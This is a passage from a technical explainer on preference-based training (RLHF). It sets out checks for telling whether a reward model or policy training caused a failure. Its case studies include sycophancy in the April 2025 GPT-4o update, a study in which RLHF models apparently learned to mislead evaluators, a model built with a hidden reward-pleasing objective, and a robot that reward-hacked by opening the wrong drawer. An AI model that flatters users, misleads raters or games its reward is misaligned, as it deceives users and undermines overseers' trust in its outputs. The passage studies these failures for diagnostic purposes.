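Because it merges the stages, the method never has to choose among rewards that differ only by potential shaping or successor redistribution. It also has no free constant that could push the agent towards stopping or continuing, since the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. But like the shortcut of taking the highest estimated advantage, the method is safe only if people judge by regret.

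Direct methods use the same comparisons as the two-stage method, so it isn't obvious why the two-stage method should ever do better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling new answers from the policy doesn't create any. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly matching sets of functions, and training is exact, both methods produce the same policy. This follows from the formula for the implicit reward, which pairs every policy with a reward function.

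They find the most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A fairly simple reward model can then fit the comparisons, and the second stage only considers policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The direct method must search all policies, which takes more data. In the example, a simple rule that separates A from B may also give C a low score, which rules out the policy that mostly gives C.

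The advantage therefore comes from assuming that R* is simple, not from additional evidence. If R* is simple, the assumption leads to a good choice among the rewards that fit the data. But if raters care about something more complicated, it can lead to a bad one, as in Ackermann and colleagues' example of a straight line fitted to a preference for medium-length answers.

The following table sets out what the comparisons leave open in single-turn training, and what settles it under each route.

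| Left open by the comparisons | Two stages | One stage |
|---|---|---|
| The offset for each prompt | Remains in R̂ but doesn't affect the policy | Cancels in the loss |
| The value of answers that nobody compared | How R̂ generalises, then training on its scores | How the policy generalises |
| Behaviour on prompts unlike those in training | How the policy generalises | How the policy generalises |
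| Which reward to use for a new policy | Developers can reuse R̂, with its errors | Developers can use the implicit reward, with its errors |

The ambiguity that remains after the merger concerns answers and situations outside the data, and it is harder to locate. With two stages, developers can check whether R̂ gives C a high score. If it does, the reward is at fault, and if it doesn't, they can look at policy training. With one stage, if the policy gives C more often than the starting model did, its implicit reward automatically favours C. Comparing the policy with its implicit reward therefore can't show where the mistake came from. Developers need a judgement of C from outside the training process, such as a new comparison by a rater.

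## Audits and incidents: finding which stage failed

Suppose that some weeks after release, the internet assistant agrees with a customer that her router is broken when the real problem is a damaged cable in the street. The answer alone doesn't show whether R̂ scores agreement too highly or the policy's training conversations included no mistaken customers. Fixing the first problem requires new comparisons and a new R̂, while fixing the second requires new training conversations.

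The usual evidence doesn't show which stage failed. As Casper and colleagues point out, developers mostly evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and having people judge the results. Those judgments depend on every choice made in policy training as well as on R̂. And because human approval is both the training signal and the test, errors in the two tend to occur together. Four checks, done in order, narrow down the source of the failure.

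### Scoring the behaviour with the reward model

Developers first find a good answer to the prompt that produced the bad one and score both answers with R̂. The two answers must share a prompt because R̂'s scores may have a different offset for each prompt.

If the bad answer scores higher than a better one, R̂ has an error that training could have exploited. This doesn't prove that R̂ caused the behavior, since the starting model may already have behaved that way. Running the starting model on the same prompts would show whether it did.

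R̂ can be at fault, rather than policy training, even when it scores the good answer highest. Suppose the starting model corrects a mistaken customer 20% of the time, confirms the mistake 20% of the time and otherwise gives a vague answer. R̂ scores these answers 2, 1.5 and 0. Under the earlier formula for the best policy with a drift penalty, with λ at 1, corrections rise to 50% of answers and confirmations to 30%. Confirmations become more common even though R̂ ranks all three answers correctly, because they still score far above the vague answers they replace. If R̂ had scored confirmations at −1, they would have fallen to 3%.

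Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general condition. Training to the optimum makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt exactly when

E[exp(R̂/λ) | answers with the behaviour] > E[exp(R̂/λ) | answers without it],

where both averages run over the starting model's answers. When training moves the policy only slightly, this reduces to comparing the average scores of the two groups. The test needs no trained policy, so developers can run it before training. The result can also change with the strength of training. With λ at 0.25 in the example, confirmations fall to 12%, because the half-point lead of corrections now counts for much more.

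A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is little help in finding which stage failed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports poor policies despite very low test error in the reward models, even when the researchers kept adding comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour.

### Relabelling under better conditions

The next check is to have people compare the same two answers again, once under the original conditions and once with more time, better tools or knowledge of how things turned out. In the assistant example, raters in the second comparison might see the engineer's report on the cable.

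| R̂ scores higher | Quick raters choose | Careful raters choose | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Confirming | Correcting | The feedback: what raters could see or had time to check |
| Confirming | Correcting | Correcting | The fit of R̂: its choice model, or a lack of such comparisons |
| Correcting | Correcting | Correcting | Policy training, or too small a lead for correcting |

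For failures in the second row, the comparison data can help narrow down the cause. If the data include no mistaken customers, the fitting procedure extrapolated the score for confirming a mistake from other comparisons. If they include many and R̂ still doesn't match the raters' judgments, the cause is more likely to be the choice model or the reward model's limited flexibility.

If careful raters also choose the confirming response, rater error is still possible, because careful people can be wrong too. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

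In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguished correctness, the ratings of people with limited time, and the reward used in training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program, and the researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. They reported that evaluators approved wrong answers more often after RLHF, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

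These numbers are unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The study's design is still good for locating a fault, but it can't make up for faulty training.

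### Training a fresh policy on the same reward

Developers can also freeze R̂ and train a second policy from the same starting model, with the same prompts but a new random seed. If the habit returns, it wasn't an accident of one training run. Either stage could still be at fault, though, because the prompts still include no mistaken customers, and a policy trained on them could learn the same habit even with a perfect R̂.

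Developers can separate them with a further run, in which they replace R̂ with a reward corrected using the careful labels and leave everything else unchanged. If the habit disappears, R̂ was at least a necessary part of the cause. If it stays, the training conversations or the starting model are worth examining.

A newly trained policy can behave well even if R̂ is wrong. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that gave wrong scores in a changed environment but still produced a good policy there. In another environment, a learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed its goal. Bad behavior from a new policy is also hard to interpret. McKinney and colleagues found that a new policy can fail on a reward that worked well for the original policy.

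A fresh policy should first train for as long as the original, because longer training can expose new problems. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested rewards that already contained a learned correction, using new seeds and longer training. Most of these rewards held up, but in a glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. Problems that appear only after the original training length matter for future use of R̂, but they don't explain the incident.

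### Testing on situations absent from training

For the last check, developers write conversations of a kind missing from the training data, and similar conversations of a kind the data included. They then score the answers with R̂ and have careful raters judge them.

If the assistant fails only in the new conversations, and R̂ scores good answers there clearly higher than bad ones, the evidence points to the policy gap. The mixtures built by Barzdukas and colleagues are a pure case of this gap, because the reward was correct and accuracy fell to zero only on questions left out of training.

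R̂ may also favour the bad answer in the new conversations. That error didn't cause the failure, because R̂ never scored such answers during training.

The check depends on knowing what the model was trained on, which is hard with a language model whose training data includes much of the internet. Passing the check is also weak evidence, because developers can test only the situations they thought of.

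### A reward that passes one check and fails another

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the checks disagree. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Its reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images against a written instruction.

On the untrained robot's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the upper drawer instead of the correct one, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. These wrong-drawer failures made up about a sixth of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall accuracy. Successes still did not score worse than wrong-drawer failures, and someone who checked only the ranking would have judged the reward sound.

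Training on Robometer then raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Luo and colleagues also trained the same starting policy in the same way, but with the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task as the reward. Success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Only the reward differed, so the Robometer reward caused the additional wrong-drawer failures.

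Comparing wrong-drawer failures with all the robot's other attempts resolves the disagreement. Most attempts made little progress and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher, so training turned poor attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a second task, in which the robot had to stack the right cube. Of three cube arrangements, they flagged one in advance as prone to the same kind of failure. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

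They also changed the suspected error directly by re-rendering the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. After training on these images, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. The pattern also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after Robometer training and in 10% after training on the completion record.

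This is about as clear as a diagnosis can be, but it relied on a simulator's record of which drawer moved. Nobody has such a record for whether a conversation went well. The experiment also doesn't show whether ambiguity, poor labels or something else caused Robometer to overrate the wrong drawer.

### An audit with a known answer

When a released model misbehaves, nobody can check the auditors' diagnosis against a known cause. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues addressed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) by building a model whose fault they knew.

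"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes an experiment in which researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that presented these biases as fact, then trained it to act on 47 of them. The model also acted on the five left out of the second stage of training.

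The model could have learned the 47 trained biases as separate habits, or it could have learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour. Its behaviour on those 47 fits both explanations equally well, but its behaviour on the other five biases supports the second. However, the documents had also described those five and may have encouraged the behaviour directly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later found that training on documents that attribute a behaviour to a model can be enough to produce it.

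Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all identified the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only one unsuccessful team, skill or luck could also explain the difference.

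The auditors had found what the model pursued, but that didn't show which stage was at fault. If they had found the same objective in an ordinary model, a real R̂ might have had all 52 biases, or it might have had only 47 and the policy might have extended the pattern to the other five. They would have needed to score those five habits with R̂ to tell which had happened. The biases here were invented, so the model's beliefs about reward models were no guide to any real one.

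A model deliberately built with a known fault is useful for testing auditors. It can show that a method finds at least one fault of a given kind, but not how often the method would succeed after ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues give reason for caution. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator make ten guesses about each. With its best tool, some of the investigator's guesses were right in 58% of runs. The rate was above 80% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Since Marks and colleagues also relied on documents, their model may have been easier to audit than one with a naturally acquired fault.

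The contrast is starker in Wen and colleagues' study, where a probe of a model's internal activity detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly but did no better than chance on errors that came from their own RLHF. The bugs in their training weaken this comparison too. The *AuditBench* models learned their behaviours by imitation, without a reward model, so researchers can use them to test whether auditors find a behaviour, but not whether auditors can trace it to a stage.

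### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

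OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

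Changes that are harmless individually can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and user ratings do the opposite. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.4. Moving 0.15 of the weight to user ratings cuts that lead to 0.1, and a second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Testing each change alone would not have revealed the problem.

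OpenAI's other tests didn't catch the sycophancy either. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it based on the trial. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so an error in one was likely to appear in the other.

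The published facts suggest that the fault was in the reward. If the main signal had been restraining sycophancy and lost influence, the combined reward probably favoured sycophantic answers, and the policy learned to give them. The expert testers' doubts also fit the first row of the relabelling table, with casual users as the quick raters and the experts as the careful ones. But the experts mainly noticed a change in tone and style, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

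The company has not published the checks that would show which stage failed: scores for sycophantic and candid answers under the old and new rewards, and results from retraining without the thumbs signal. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so the policy could have carried agreeable habits into long relationships with users, which training covered poorly. The facts are consistent with such a policy gap, but can also be explained without one.

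### The goblins of 2026

A later case makes it easier to tell which stage failed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that the word "goblin" appeared mostly in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses.

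OpenAI then ran the first check described above, comparing outputs with and without creature words on the same training tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This is direct evidence of a reward error, or at least of a reward for something nobody had intended to encourage.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as creature words became more common in samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. The reward error explains the habit where the reward applied, but its spread to other conversations depended on how the policy generalised. The formula of Shapira and colleagues cannot describe this spread, because it treats the answers to each prompt separately. In that idealised setting, a reward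 on Nerdy prompts affects no other prompts, so every increase in a bad habit must come from the reward on the prompt where it appears.

The separation isn't complete, because developers had reused some of the models' outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model was never released with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The habit could have spread because the policy generalised from Nerdy conversations to others, because later models imitated the examples, or both. A training run that kept the Nerdy reward but removed creature words from the examples would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI reports removing the reward and filtering the data, but gives no results for either change alone.
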